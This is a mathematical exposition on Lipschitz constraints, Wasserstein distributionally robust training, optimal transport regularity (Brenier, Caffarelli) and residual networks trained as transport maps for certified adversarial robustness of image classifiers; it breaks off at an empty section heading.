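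With $\xi = 0$, LiST settled at a constant of about 34.7. Its certified accuracy at that point is uncertain, because the paper reports 34.5% in one table and 25.8% in another for a run with the same constant. With $\xi = 3$, it performs similarly to the fixed network with $L = 4$, but is slightly less accurate and slightly more robust. LiST mainly improves calibration and chooses $L$ automatically, and it improves the trade-off curve only a little. The calibration advantage also depends on the comparison, because Chiron and colleagues did not rescale the fixed networks' scores after training. Rescaling would improve those networks' calibration and leave every certified radius unchanged.

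They also trained an ordinary ResNet-18 adversarially. Its accuracy was 87.0%, and 61.9% under AutoAttack at 0.5. The latter is almost nine points higher than for the best network in the table, but none of the ResNet-18's predictions are certified.

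## Lipschitz penalties as protection against shifted data

The data a network receives in use may differ from its training data, for example because the camera has changed or an attacker has altered the images. Distributionally robust training prepares for this by minimising the expected loss under the worst distribution close to the training data. Here the Wasserstein distance measures how far the data have shifted, whereas in the losses of the previous section it was used to compare two classes.

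Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, write the problem as

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\; W_1(P,Q)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\, \ell_\theta(x,y),$$

where $P$ puts equal weight on each training example and $\ell_\theta$ is the loss of the network with weights $\theta$. The distributions $Q$ within distance $\rho$ of $P$ form a Wasserstein ball, and $\rho = 0$ gives ordinary training.

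If the ball contains the distribution that new data come from, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the expected loss on new data. For images, guaranteeing that it does would require a very large ball. Under the general guarantee, the radius shrinks like $N^{-1/(n+1)}$ for $N$ examples with $n$ input values each. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, this factor is 0.996, compared with 1 for a single image. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtain a much better rate by restricting the functions they consider, but in practice, people training a deep network choose the radius $\rho$ according to how much shift they want to guard against.

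### A bound from the Lipschitz constant

The inner problem ranges over infinitely many distributions, but a short argument bounds it. Suppose that a shift can move the inputs but not change their labels. Let $\Lambda$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the input. Divided by $\Lambda$, the loss is 1-Lipschitz, so by Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality its mean under $Q$ exceeds its mean under $P$ by at most $W_1(P,Q)$, which is at most $\rho$. Multiplying by $\Lambda$ again gives

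$$\max_{Q:\; W_1(P,Q)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q \ell \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P \ell + \rho\Lambda.$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus a Lipschitz penalty with weight $\rho$. Minimising it lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss without requiring a search for the worst distribution.

The constant $\Lambda$ belongs to the loss rather than the network, but the network's Lipschitz constant $L$ bounds it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores has norm at most $\sqrt{2}$, so $\Lambda \le \sqrt{2}L$. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the penalty is therefore at most $\sqrt{2}\rho$, whatever the network's weights.

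### When the bound is exact

Take ten points with label $+1$ at $0.2, 0.3, \dots, 1.1$, the score $f(x) = x$, and the hinge loss $\max(0,\, 0.5 - x)$. The first three points have losses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the others have zero loss, so the mean loss is 0.06. Here $\Lambda = 1$, so for $\rho = 0.1$ the bound is $0.06 + 1 \cdot 0.1 = 0.16$.

An average budget of 0.1 over ten points allows a total movement of 1.0, all of which can go to a single point. If the point at 0.2 moves to $-0.8$, its loss rises from 0.3 to 1.3 and the mean loss rises to exactly 0.16.

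Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the bound is exact for every linear score $\langle w, x\rangle$ with a convex Lipschitz loss, provided that inputs can be any vector and labels cannot change. For the hinge and logistic losses, the penalty is then $\rho\|w\|_*$. The dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the Euclidean length of $w$ if movement is measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, and the sum of the absolute values of its entries if movement is measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Such penalties were in use long before anyone derived them from transport, and the theorem shows that their weight $\rho$ can be interpreted as the size of a shift.

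Approaching the bound can require moving a very small share of the data very far. Suppose the hinge in the example is $\max(0,\, 0.1-x)$, so that every point starts with zero loss and the bound is 0.1. Moving the whole point at 0.2 by 1.0 gives a mean loss of 0.09. Moving a tenth of its weight by 10 gives 0.099, and moving smaller fractions further brings the loss as close to 0.1 as we like. Images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 cannot be moved arbitrarily far, because no two are more than about 55 apart.

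Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, extend the result beyond linear scores. They prove that the bound is exact whenever the loss is a convex function of the input (and satisfies a mild continuity condition). For other losses it exceeds the true worst case by some amount $\Delta$, with

$$0 \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; \rho\Lambda - \max\!\big(0,\; \rho\Lambda_{\text{co}} - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell - \ell_{\text{co}}]\big).$$

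Here $\ell_{\text{co}}$ is the convex envelope of the loss, the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds it, and $\Lambda_{\text{co}}$ is the envelope's Lipschitz constant.

Convexity is sufficient but not necessary. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) proves that equality also holds if the loss rises at its steepest possible average rate between a data point and some point a fixed distance away, or if its average rate of increase approaches that maximum as the distance tends to infinity.

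### Why it is loose for deep networks

A deep network's loss is not convex in the input, and it can be steep only in places far from the data. Suppose all the data are at 0, and the loss is 0 up to $x = 0.5$, rises to 1 at $x = 0.51$ and stays there. Then $\Lambda = 100$, and for $\rho = 0.1$ the bound is 10, although the loss never exceeds 1. The worst shift moves as much of the data to 0.51 as the budget allows, a share of $0.1/0.51$, so the mean loss is 0.196 and the bound is 51 times too high. The convex envelope of this loss is zero everywhere, so the formula for $\Delta$ guarantees only that the bound's excess is at most 10.

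The constant $\Lambda$ is also unknown for most deep networks. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues replace it with the product of the layers' norms, which keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. With $\rho = 0.01$ and a loss of slope 1 in the score, the product gives a penalty of 192 for Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, while the steepest gradient they found would give about 0.17. For this reason, Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018) recommend keeping every layer's constant below 1 in *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness*.

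Some evidence suggests that Lipschitz bounds are tight for simpler nonlinear models. Cranko and colleagues (2020) generated 100 random classifiers, each a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on MNIST images. A PGD attack on these classifiers reached losses close to the Lipschitz bound. But these functions have one layer and a Lipschitz constant that is easy to estimate, so the result does not carry over to deep networks.

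### Adversarial training as a Wasserstein problem

Adversarial training allows every input to move by at most $\epsilon$. The distributions these moves can produce also form a Wasserstein ball, for the distance $W_\infty$, which is the length of the longest move under the transport plan that makes this length as small as possible. A $W_1$ ball limits the average move instead, and a $W_2$ ball limits the average squared move.

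The table shows the difference on the ten points, using a radius of 0.1 for all three balls and the original hinge loss, $\max(0,\,0.5-x)$. A point counts as misclassified once it reaches zero, and an attacker may move part of a point's weight.

| Ball | Furthest move of one whole point | Worst accuracy | Worst mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_\infty$ | 0.1 | 100% | 0.100 |
| $W_2$ | 0.316 | 83% | 0.123 |
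| $W_1$ | 1.0 | 68% | 0.160 |

In the $W_\infty$ ball no point can reach the boundary, since the nearest is 0.2 away. In the $W_1$ ball the attacker can move the three nearest points to the boundary, by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and use the remaining 0.1 to move a fifth of the next point's mass there. Moving a single point by 1.0 gives the same worst mean loss but only one error, so the shift that maximises the loss need not cause the most errors.

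An average move is never longer than the longest one, so the $W_1$ ball contains the $W_2$ ball of the same radius, which contains the $W_\infty$ ball. Therefore

$$\text{adversarial loss} \;\le\; \text{worst loss in the } W_1 \text{ ball} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P\ell + \epsilon\Lambda,$$

where the adversarial loss is the exact worst case that adversarial training tries to reduce. A Lipschitz penalty thus limits what any attack within the budget can do to the average loss.

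Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, measured how much more damage an attacker can do when the perturbation limit applies to the average across images instead of to each image. Their method searches for the nearest misclassified version of each image, then prioritises the images that need the smallest changes. They tested a ResNet-18 with 84.59% accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, at a radius of 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The most damaging attacks reduced accuracy to 55.54% for the $W_\infty$ ball, 25.19% for $W_2$ and 12.89% for $W_1$. The two lower figures are consistent with the network's usual robustness score, because the $W_2$ and $W_1$ attackers may change some images by far more than 8/255.

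### What the penalty guarantees

A bound on the average loss gives a bound on the share of errors. As Le and colleagues calculate, the cross-entropy loss of a misclassified input is at least $\log 2$, about 0.693. Under any shift in the $W_1$ ball, the error rate is therefore at most

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_P\ell + \sqrt{2}L\rho}{0.693}.$$

For $L = 1$ and $\rho = 36/255$, the Lipschitz term adds 0.29 to the bound, so even with an ordinary loss of zero we could rule out only error rates above 29%. For $L = 10$ the term is 2.9, and the bound is useless because no error rate exceeds 1.

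The margin certificate is more informative because it applies to each input separately. With $L = 10$, it still proves a prediction stable at 36/255 if its margin is above 2.0. A low average loss does not show which inputs have such a margin, and the loss can be low even if a tiny change would make the network misclassify some inputs. Someone who trains with a Lipschitz penalty must still compute the certificates afterwards.

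Replacing errors with a loss can also reverse the ranking of classifiers. Le and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy and several other common losses, a classifier with no errors anywhere in the ball can have a higher worst-case loss than one that is wrong almost everywhere. Suppose there are ten classes and all the images belong to one of them. One classifier always scores the correct class just above nine equal rivals, so it is always right, but its loss is about $\log 10 = 2.30$. Another always scores a single rival just above the correct class and the other eight far below, so it is always wrong, but its loss is only about 0.69. Neither classifier's scores depend on the image, so no shift changes these figures, and robust training would favour the classifier that is always wrong. The example is artificial, but Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which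 the one with fewer errors had the higher cross-entropy.

### Small shifts and gradient penalties

For small shifts, the gradients at the data can replace the global constant. García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*, consider Wasserstein balls $W_p$ of radius $\delta$, with $p$ between 2 and infinity. They prove that the worst expected loss equals

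$$\mathbb{E}_P\ell + \delta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla_x \ell\|_*^q\big)^{1/q} + O(\delta^2), \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q = 1.$$

For $p = \infty$, the case of adversarial training, $q$ is 1 and the penalty is the average gradient norm. For $p = 2$, the penalty is the root mean square of the gradient norms. If nine examples have gradient norm 0.1 and one has 2.0, the penalty per unit of $\delta$ is 0.29 for $W_\infty$ and 0.64 for $W_2$. The $W_1$ bound would use a constant of at least 2.0, since the attacker could use the whole budget on the most sensitive example.

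This penalty is much easier to compute than a Lipschitz constant, because it needs only gradients at the training examples. The theorem also explains why penalising the loss gradient, an older method, has an effect similar to that of adversarial training at small budgets. But it requires the loss to have bounded second derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks, and the second-order term it neglects can be large. With a gradient of 0.1 and a second derivative of 100, a move of 36/255 gives a first-order term of 0.014 and a second-order term of 1.0. The result cannot certify robustness, because it is an approximation for small $\delta$ and not an upper bound.

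### Searching for the worst shift in deep networks

Recent work on deep networks mostly approximates the worst distribution directly. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed radius with a price. The adversary may move a training example $\hat z$ to any $z$ but pays $\lambda\|z-\hat z\|^2$, so it maximises

$$\ell(z) - \lambda\|z-\hat z\|^2.$$

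If $\lambda$ is more than half the Lipschitz constant $M$ of the loss gradient, this function has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it. But such a large $\lambda$ also restricts the adversary. At the peak, the loss gradient equals $2\lambda(z-\hat z)$, so no example moves further than $\Lambda/(2\lambda)$, which is less than $\Lambda/M$. For $\Lambda = 10$ and $M = 1{,}000$, this limit is 0.01. If $\lambda$ is small enough to allow substantial attacks, the function again has the many peaks that make adversarial training hard.

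Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that an optimal adversary matches the original examples to the altered ones with the smallest possible total squared distance. If exchanging some destinations would shorten that distance, the exchange would reduce the transport penalty without changing the set of altered examples, and so without changing the total loss. In the opening example of moving 0 and 1 to 2 and 3, an adversary whose paths cross incurs a penalty of $10\lambda$ instead of $8\lambda$ for the same altered data. Gradient ascent from each example separately avoids crossings on a line if its steps are small enough, but the researchers give an example in the plane where it doesn't minimise the total squared distance.

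They propose two remedies. One alternates gradient ascent with reassigning the altered examples to the starting points that give the lowest transport cost. The other trains a network to be convex and uses its gradient as the adversary's map, which rules out waste by construction. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters, the convex network gave the best robustness overall. Both remedies only approximate the worst case, so neither provides a robustness certificate.

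## When an optimal transport map is Lipschitz

OTAD and the convex network that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used as an adversary both rely on Brenier's theorem, which describes the optimal map when the cost is squared distance. OTAD also relies on later results about how smooth that map is. Gai and colleagues cite those results as grounds for expecting a transport map to be locally Lipschitz.

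### Brenier's theorem

Let the source distribution $\mu$ and the target distribution $\nu$ both lie in a bounded region. As De Philippis and Figalli (2013), in *The Monge-Ampère equation and its link to optimal transportation*, state the theorem, if $\mu$ has a density, then there is exactly one optimal transport map $T$ from $\mu$ to $\nu$ (ignoring sets of inputs with probability zero), and

$$T(x) = \nabla\varphi(x)$$

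for some convex function $\varphi$, the potential. The target needs no density. The converse also holds. Paty, d'Aspremont and Cuturi (2019), in *Regularity as Regularization*, note that the gradient of a convex function is always the optimal map from $\mu$ to whatever distribution it produces.

To see where convexity comes from, expand the cost:

$$\|x-T(x)\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|T(x)\|^2 - 2\langle x, T(x)\rangle.$$

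The averages of the first two terms depend only on $\mu$ and $\nu$, so the cheapest map is the one with the largest average of $\langle x,T(x)\rangle$. If it sends $x_1$ to $y_1$ and $x_2$ to $y_2$, exchanging the destinations cannot increase this average. Hence

$$\langle x_1-x_2,\; y_1-y_2\rangle \ge 0,$$

a property called monotonicity. On a line it means that the map keeps points in order, as in the opening example of moving 0 and 1 to 2 and 3.

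In higher dimensions, checking pairs of points isn't enough to show that a map is optimal. Rotating a disc by a quarter turn makes the inner product above exactly zero for every pair, so the rotation is monotone. But it isn't optimal, because it carries the uniform distribution on the disc to itself, and leaving every point in place does the same without moving anything. If a map has a convex potential, exchanging destinations among three or more points can't lower the transport cost either.

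The theorem requires the source to have a density because a map cannot split the mass at a point. Suppose the source is spread evenly along the vertical segment from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, and the target lies half on the same segment shifted left by 1 and half on the segment shifted right by 1. The optimal plan sends half of the mass at every point left and half right, which no map can do. This source has no density in the plane because it lies on a line. Images may have the same problem, since Gai and colleagues observe that high-dimensional data tend to lie close to a lower-dimensional surface.

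A finite training set has no density, but part of the theory still applies. Goldman (2019) states in *A variational approach to regularity theory in optimal transportation* that every optimal plan, even one between finite sets, follows the slopes of some convex function. This function has several slopes at a kink, so the plan may still split the mass at that point between several destinations.

### From the potential to the Lipschitz constant

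A convex function is $L$-smooth if its gradient satisfies

$$\|\nabla\varphi(x)-\nabla\varphi(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for all $x$ and $x'$. Since $T = \nabla\varphi$, the transport map is $L$-Lipschitz exactly when its potential is $L$-smooth. For a potential with second derivatives, this means that the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives lie between 0 and $L$. For example, $\varphi(x) = \tfrac12(3x_1^2 + 0.5x_2^2)$ gives the map $(3x_1,\, 0.5x_2)$, with $L = 3$.

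"Smooth" here means that the potential's gradient is $L$-Lipschitz for some finite $L$. The function $x^4/4$ has derivatives of every order, but its gradient $x^3$ gets steeper without limit, so no finite $L$ works on the whole line. If the potential has a kink, the map jumps there, so no finite $L$ works even on a small interval around the kink.

On a line, the optimal map sends each point to the place in the target with the same share of the mass to its left. If the source has density $f$ and the target has density $g$ on an interval, the map's slope is

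$$T'(x) = \frac{f(x)}{g(T(x))}.$$

If $f$ never exceeds 2 and $g$ never falls below 0.5, the slope is at most 4. In higher dimensions, the same density ratio equals the product of the eigenvalues of the potential's second derivatives. This equation, the Monge-Ampère equation, does not limit the largest eigenvalue. The map

$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (0.01\,x_1,\; 100\,x_2)$$

carries the uniform distribution on a disc to the uniform distribution on an ellipse of the same area. The ratio is 1 everywhere, yet the Lipschitz constant is 100.

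### Caffarelli's theorem

Luis Caffarelli found conditions under which the optimal map is nevertheless continuous. In the basic version, there are three premises:

- Both distributions occupy bounded open regions.
- Each density has an upper bound and a lower bound above zero on its region.
- The target region is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Under these premises the map is locally Hölder continuous, which is weaker than locally Lipschitz. A map is Hölder continuous with exponent $\alpha$ if

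$$\|T(x)-T(x')\| \le C\,\|x-x'\|^\alpha$$

for some constant $C$ and some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Only $\alpha = 1$ gives the Lipschitz condition. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and $C = 1$, a change of 0.0001 in the input may change the output by 0.01, a hundred times as much, and the factor grows as the input change shrinks.

The theorem guarantees a locally Lipschitz map only if the densities are also Hölder continuous. The map then has a continuous derivative inside the source region. The table lists the results that De Philippis and Figalli survey and one from their earlier paper, *Partial Regularity for optimal transport maps* (De Philippis and Figalli, 2012). All assume bounded regions and densities with upper and lower bounds as above.

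| Further condition on the densities | Regions | Continuity of the map |
|---|---|---|
| None | Convex target | Locally Hölder, for some exponent |
| Hölder continuous | Convex target | Locally Lipschitz |
| Hölder continuous up to the edge | Both uniformly convex with smooth edges | Lipschitz on the whole source region |
| None | Any target | Locally Hölder, for some exponent, outside a closed set of zero volume |
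| Continuous | Any target | Locally Hölder, for every exponent below 1, outside such a set |
| Hölder continuous | Any target | Locally Lipschitz outside such a set |

Gai and colleagues combine the premises of the first row with the conclusion of the second, writing that for bounded densities and a convex target, Caffarelli proved the map "locally Lipschitz". This is true on a line, by the slope formula, but false in general. De Philippis and Figalli describe a counterexample by Wang: for any power $p > 1$, there is a potential whose density ratio lies between two positive constants, but whose second derivatives, raised to the power $p$, do not have a finite integral. If the map were locally Lipschitz, those derivatives would be locally bounded and the integral would be finite on every smaller region. The example also works for a convex target, because the source can be restricted to the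 part that maps into a small disc around the image of the point where the map fails to be Lipschitz.

The statement holds if we also assume that the densities are Hölder continuous. This is a mild assumption in analysis, but nobody can check it for the distribution of photographs.

Even when the repaired theorem applies, it doesn't give the size of the constant. The map from the disc to the ellipse satisfies every condition in the third row, but its constant could be 100 or a million. The result is also only local, so the constant may grow without limit towards the edge of the source region. The theorem therefore cannot provide a certified radius, which requires a number for $L$.

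Another of Caffarelli's results, the contraction theorem, gives an explicit Lipschitz constant. As Paty and colleagues state it, the map is 1-Lipschitz if the source density is the standard Gaussian density times $e^{V}$ and the target density is the standard Gaussian density times $e^{-W}$, with $V$ and $W$ convex. These conditions make the source "fatter" than the Gaussian and the target "thinner". For instance, the map from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 to one with standard deviation 0.5 is $x/2$. *Global Regularity Estimates for Optimal Transport via Entropic Regularisation* (2025) derives more general bounds of this type from smoothness conditions on the source and convexity conditions on the target.

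The contraction theorem does not apply to image classification. The target density it requires has a single peak, which rules out features that form a separate cluster for each class. The theorem also requires the source density to be positive everywhere, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

### Why the target has to be convex

De Philippis and Figalli give an example, due to Caffarelli, in which every premise holds except convexity. The source is the uniform distribution on a disc of radius 1. To form the target, cut the disc along its vertical diameter and move the right half one unit to the right and the left half one unit to the left. The optimal map makes just these movements:

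$$T(x) = \begin{cases} x + (1,0) & \text{if } x_1 > 0, \\ x - (1,0) & \text{if } x_1 < 0. \end{cases}$$

The optimal map that cuts a disc along $x_1 = 0$ and moves each half outward by 1 has potential $\tfrac12\|x\|^2 + |x_1|$, which is convex but has a kink along the cut. Two points on either side of the cut, however close, end up at least 2 apart. The optimal map is still discontinuous if a thin enough strip of target mass joins the half-discs. De Philippis and Figalli (2012) state that for any non-convex target region, there are smooth densities for which the optimal map is discontinuous.

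The set of discontinuities has zero volume, as the lower half of the table shows. Goldman reports a conjecture that its dimension is one less than that of the space, like the line through the disc. Gai and colleagues use this partial regularity for non-convex targets and again claim that the map is locally Lipschitz, but bounded densities only make it Hölder continuous.

An attacker can exploit the cut even though it has zero volume, because the attacker chooses the perturbation and only needs to reach the cut. In the disc, 12.7% of the points lie within 0.1 of the cut. In a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, more than two thirds lie within 0.1 of a flat cut through the centre, and in 3,072 dimensions almost all do. Images do not fill a ball evenly, so these shares don't measure how many CIFAR-10 images lie near a cut, but they show why a result that ignores sets of zero volume can miss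 most adversarial examples.

A local Lipschitz constant certifies robustness only within the ball where it holds, so it is of little use near the cut. Around the input $(0.05, 0)$ the map has slope 1, but the other half of the disc is only 0.05 away.

### Classes that touch and samples with a gap

A simpler example shows how classification can violate the premises of Caffarelli's theorem. Let the inputs be uniform on $[0,1]$, and let the target put half of its mass at 0 and half at 1, one point for each class. Brenier's theorem applies, and the optimal map is a step function that sends every input below 1/2 to 0 and every input above 1/2 to 1. Its potential is $\max(0,\, x-\tfrac12)$. Caffarelli's theorem does not apply, because the target has no density and its two points do not form a convex set.

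Spreading out the features restores the density but not the convexity. If each class fills an interval of length 0.1 at one end of the unit interval, the map has slope 0.2 within each class but still jumps by 0.8 between them. If we also spread 1% of the target mass evenly over the gap, all the premises hold and the map is Lipschitz, but the middle 1% of the inputs is stretched over a distance of 0.8, so the slope there is 80. With 0.1% of the mass in the gap, the slope is 800. The Lipschitz constant therefore increases as the class features become more clearly separated.

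A finite sample behaves differently. Suppose the training set has just two points, 0.4 with feature 0 and 0.6 with feature 1. A straight line joins them with slope

$$\frac{1-0}{0.6-0.4} = 5,$$

and no function through both can have a smaller Lipschitz constant. In general, any map that sends the training points $x_i$ to the features $z_i$ has

$$L \;\ge\; \max_{i\ne j} \frac{\|z_i-z_j\|}{\|x_i-x_j\|}.$$

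The constant depends on how far apart the features are relative to the distance between their inputs. It can be finite on a sample even if the classes touch. In the previous example, with touching classes, 1,000 evenly spaced inputs would leave a gap of 0.001 at the boundary and force a slope of at least 1,000. The between-class ratio stays bounded as the sample grows only if the classes have a true gap.

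With a slope of 5 and the threshold halfway between the features, each training point has a certified radius of $0.5/5 = 0.1$. This is half the distance between the points, so no classifier could achieve a larger radius for both. Features of 0 and 0.2 would give a slope of 1 and the same radius. The Lipschitz constant of a transport map is therefore informative only relative to the separation of its class features.

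The global Lipschitz constant makes the certified radius too small when the pair of inputs that determines it is unrelated to the class boundary. Suppose one class has inputs 0.30 and 0.32 with features $-0.4$ and 0, and the other class has input 0.6 with feature 1. The two inputs of the first class give a global constant of 20. With a threshold of 0.5, the certified radius for the input 0.32 is only 0.025, although the other class is 0.28 away.

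Gai and colleagues' results on synthetic data are consistent with the difficulty at class boundaries. They drew each class from a Gaussian cluster in 128 dimensions. When they increased the spread of the clusters from 0.1 to 0.3, the underlying network's ordinary accuracy fell only from 100% to 99%, while OTAD's fell from 100% to 78.7%. OTAD's accuracy under attack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 fell from 100% to 35.4%. Gai and colleagues attribute OTAD's loss of accuracy to neighbouring training points from the wrong class, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the Lipschitz constant.

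### What remains within a class

If features form separate clusters, the transport map can still be regular within each class. Restricted to the inputs of one class, it is still the gradient of a convex function, so by the converse of Brenier's theorem it is the optimal map from those inputs to their features. If the features of that class fill a convex region and the densities meet the conditions in the second row of the table, the map is locally Lipschitz within the class region. If the features all coincide at one point, the map is constant there. Neither case limits how much the map can change across the boundary between classes, which an attacker tries to push inputs across.

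A second limit is that Brenier's theorem determines the map only where the source has mass, and an adversarial example may lie elsewhere. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, apply the same theory to residual networks and draw a more cautious conclusion. They assume that data and features each fill a convex region with a bounded density, and correctly claim only Hölder continuity, up to an approximation error, on the data distribution's support, where clean inputs occur. They state that this regularity won't make the network more robust, because adversarial inputs tend to lie outside the support. They use the difference in the network's behaviour to detect such inputs.

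Their assumption about the features is hard to reconcile with well-separated classes. If the features fill a convex region with positive density throughout, some of them must lie arbitrarily close to any decision boundary that runs through that region.

### Regularity by theorem and regularity by constraint

Paty and colleagues impose smoothness on the map instead of proving it. They fix $L$ and look for an $L$-smooth convex potential whose gradient carries the source as close as possible to the target in Wasserstein distance. An exact match may not exist. For example, if the inputs are 0.4 and 0.6, the target features are 0 and 1, and $L = 2$, the outputs can be at most 0.4 apart, so the best fit sends the inputs to 0.3 and 0.7.

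A map of this kind is Lipschitz whatever the densities or the shape of the target, with a constant $L$ chosen in advance. However, it matches the features only approximately, and an exact match may need a larger $L$. Gai and colleagues take the same approach in OTAD. They acknowledge that the smoothness of the potential "cannot be guaranteed" and that $L$ could be very large, so they enforce smoothness, and with it the Lipschitz property, when they interpolate between training features. Caffarelli's theorem gives them only a reason to hope that a moderate $L$ will fit nearby points of the same class.

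## Training a residual network to follow a transport map

OTAD gets its transport map from a trained residual network. It treats each training input $x_i$ and its last-layer feature $z_i$ as a pair from an optimal map, and later interpolates between these pairs. If two pairs violate monotonicity, no convex potential can have those features as its gradients at the inputs, however large $L$ is. The defence therefore depends on whether training produces pairs that a convex potential can fit.

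### A residual block as one step of a flow

Imagine that every input drifts through space for one unit of time, with a velocity that depends on its position and the time:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v(x,t).$$

Euler's method, the simplest way to compute such a path, divides the time into $m$ intervals and moves the point in a straight line during each one:

$$x^k = x^{k-1} + \tfrac{1}{m}\,v(x^{k-1}, t_{k-1}).$$

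This is a residual block with $R_k = v/m$, so a network of $m$ blocks coarsely approximates a flow. The flow carries the data distribution $\mu$ to the feature distribution $\nu$ and conserves mass, because each of the $n$ training points keeps its share $1/n$.

Many flows lead from $\mu$ to $\nu$. The Benamou-Brenier formula states that the one with the least kinetic energy follows the optimal transport map:

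$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu) = \min_v \int_0^1\!\!\int \|v(x,t)\|^2\,d\mu_t(x)\,dt,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the distribution at time $t$. To see why, take a point that travels from $x$ to $y$ in one unit of time. Its average speed is at least $\|y-x\|$, and the average of its squared speed is at least the square of its average speed. Its energy is therefore at least $\|y-x\|^2$, with equality only if it moves in a straight line at constant speed. Finlay, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Neural ODE*, accordingly treat kinetic energy as an upper bound on the transport cost that becomes exact at the optimum. In the optimal flow, a point that starts at $x$ is at $(1-t)x + tT(x)$ at time $t$. Mathematicians call the resulting path from $\mu$ to $\nu$ a geodesic, the shortest route as measured by $W_2$.

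### The transport-cost penalty

In a network with $m$ blocks, the velocity in block $k$ is $mR_k$, so the kinetic energy of one point is $m\sum_k\|R_k\|^2$. Gai and colleagues drop the constant factor and add the energy to the classification loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal{L}\big(H(z_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k=1}^m \big\|R_k(x_i^{k-1})\big\|^2.$$

Here $H$ is a linear classifier that reads the features $z_i = x_i^m$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty.

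Suppose a point must travel a distance of 3 through three blocks. Equal steps give a penalty of $1^2+1^2+1^2 = 3$, while making the whole move in one block gives $3^2 = 9$. Overshooting with steps of 2, 2 and $-1$ also gives 9. In general, the penalty for moving a point a distance $D$ through $m$ blocks is at least $D^2/m$. Once the paths are straight and the steps equal, the penalty can fall further only if the transport cost, which is the total squared distance between inputs and features, falls.

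The same $\alpha$ restrains a deep network less, because 30 equal steps would cover the distance of 3 at a transport cost of only 0.3. A very large $\alpha$ makes every block pass its input through unchanged, which leaves a linear classifier on the raw inputs.

In *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks*, Karkar, Ayed and colleagues (2020) instead treat the task as a constraint and look for the network with the lowest transport cost among those with zero classification loss. To approximate this, Karkar and colleagues (2023) minimise the transport cost plus $\lambda$ times the loss, and after each step increase $\lambda$ in proportion to the remaining loss. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so $\lambda$ keeps growing and the transport cost has less and less relative weight.

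### Does the best network give an optimal map?

By an exchange argument, a network that minimises the objective must map the data to its own features optimally. Suppose instead that another way of pairing those features with the inputs had a lower total squared distance. A network that used this pairing would produce the same set of features at a lower transport cost. If its classification loss were no higher, the original network would not have been the minimiser.

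The Benamou-Brenier formula assumes a fixed target $\nu$, whereas a network learns its features during training. The exchange argument still applies, because it works for whatever features the network ends up with. Karkar and colleagues (2020) account for the learned target explicitly by defining a set of admissible targets, the feature distributions that some classifier can separate perfectly. Under technical conditions, such as a compact set of classifiers, they prove that a map of minimal cost exists and is an optimal transport map.

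Their proof assumes that the classification loss depends only on the distribution of the features. That assumption suits image generation, where only the collection of outputs matters, but a classification loss also depends on which input produced each feature. A feature on the "dog" side of the boundary is correct only if it came from a dog. A pairing with a lower transport cost may swap the features of a cat and a dog, which raises the loss.

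Suppose class A has points at 0 and 2 on a line, and class B has a point at 1. The classifier has a single threshold, and the feature of B must lie at least 1 above both features of A. The map that achieves this with the smallest total squared distance, 2, leaves the point at 0 in place and swaps the other two. The features then occupy 0, 1 and 2, the same positions as the inputs. The optimal transport map between these two sets therefore leaves every point in place, which doesn't separate the classes. So the best classifier under the penalty is not an optimal transport map, and its pairs of inputs and features violate monotonicity.

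A second dimension removes the conflict in this example. The network can move B up by 2/3 and both points of A down by 1/3. This separates the classes by 1, with a total squared distance of only 2/3. These pairs are optimal. Images have thousands of dimensions, so labels may rarely force such crossings, but only measurements on trained networks can show how often.

The exchange argument does hold within each class. Exchanging the features of two cat images leaves the total loss unchanged, so a minimiser must pair each class's inputs with its features at the least transport cost, provided the network can represent that pairing.

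This result becomes trivial if all the features of a class coincide, because every pairing within the class then has the same transport cost. Late in training, a classifier's features for each class tend to contract towards their mean, which researchers call neural collapse. According to Gai and Zhang (2021) in *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space*, *Progressive Feedforward Collapse of ResNet Training* found that the representations in a residual network's intermediate layers also move progressively towards such a structure. Gai and Zhang, two of OTAD's three developers, combine the two ideas in an idealised model in which the network carries the data along a geodesic to one point per class. In that model, only pairings between classes can make the map suboptimal, and the labels may prevent the network from improving those pairings.

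### Approximate minimisation and weight decay

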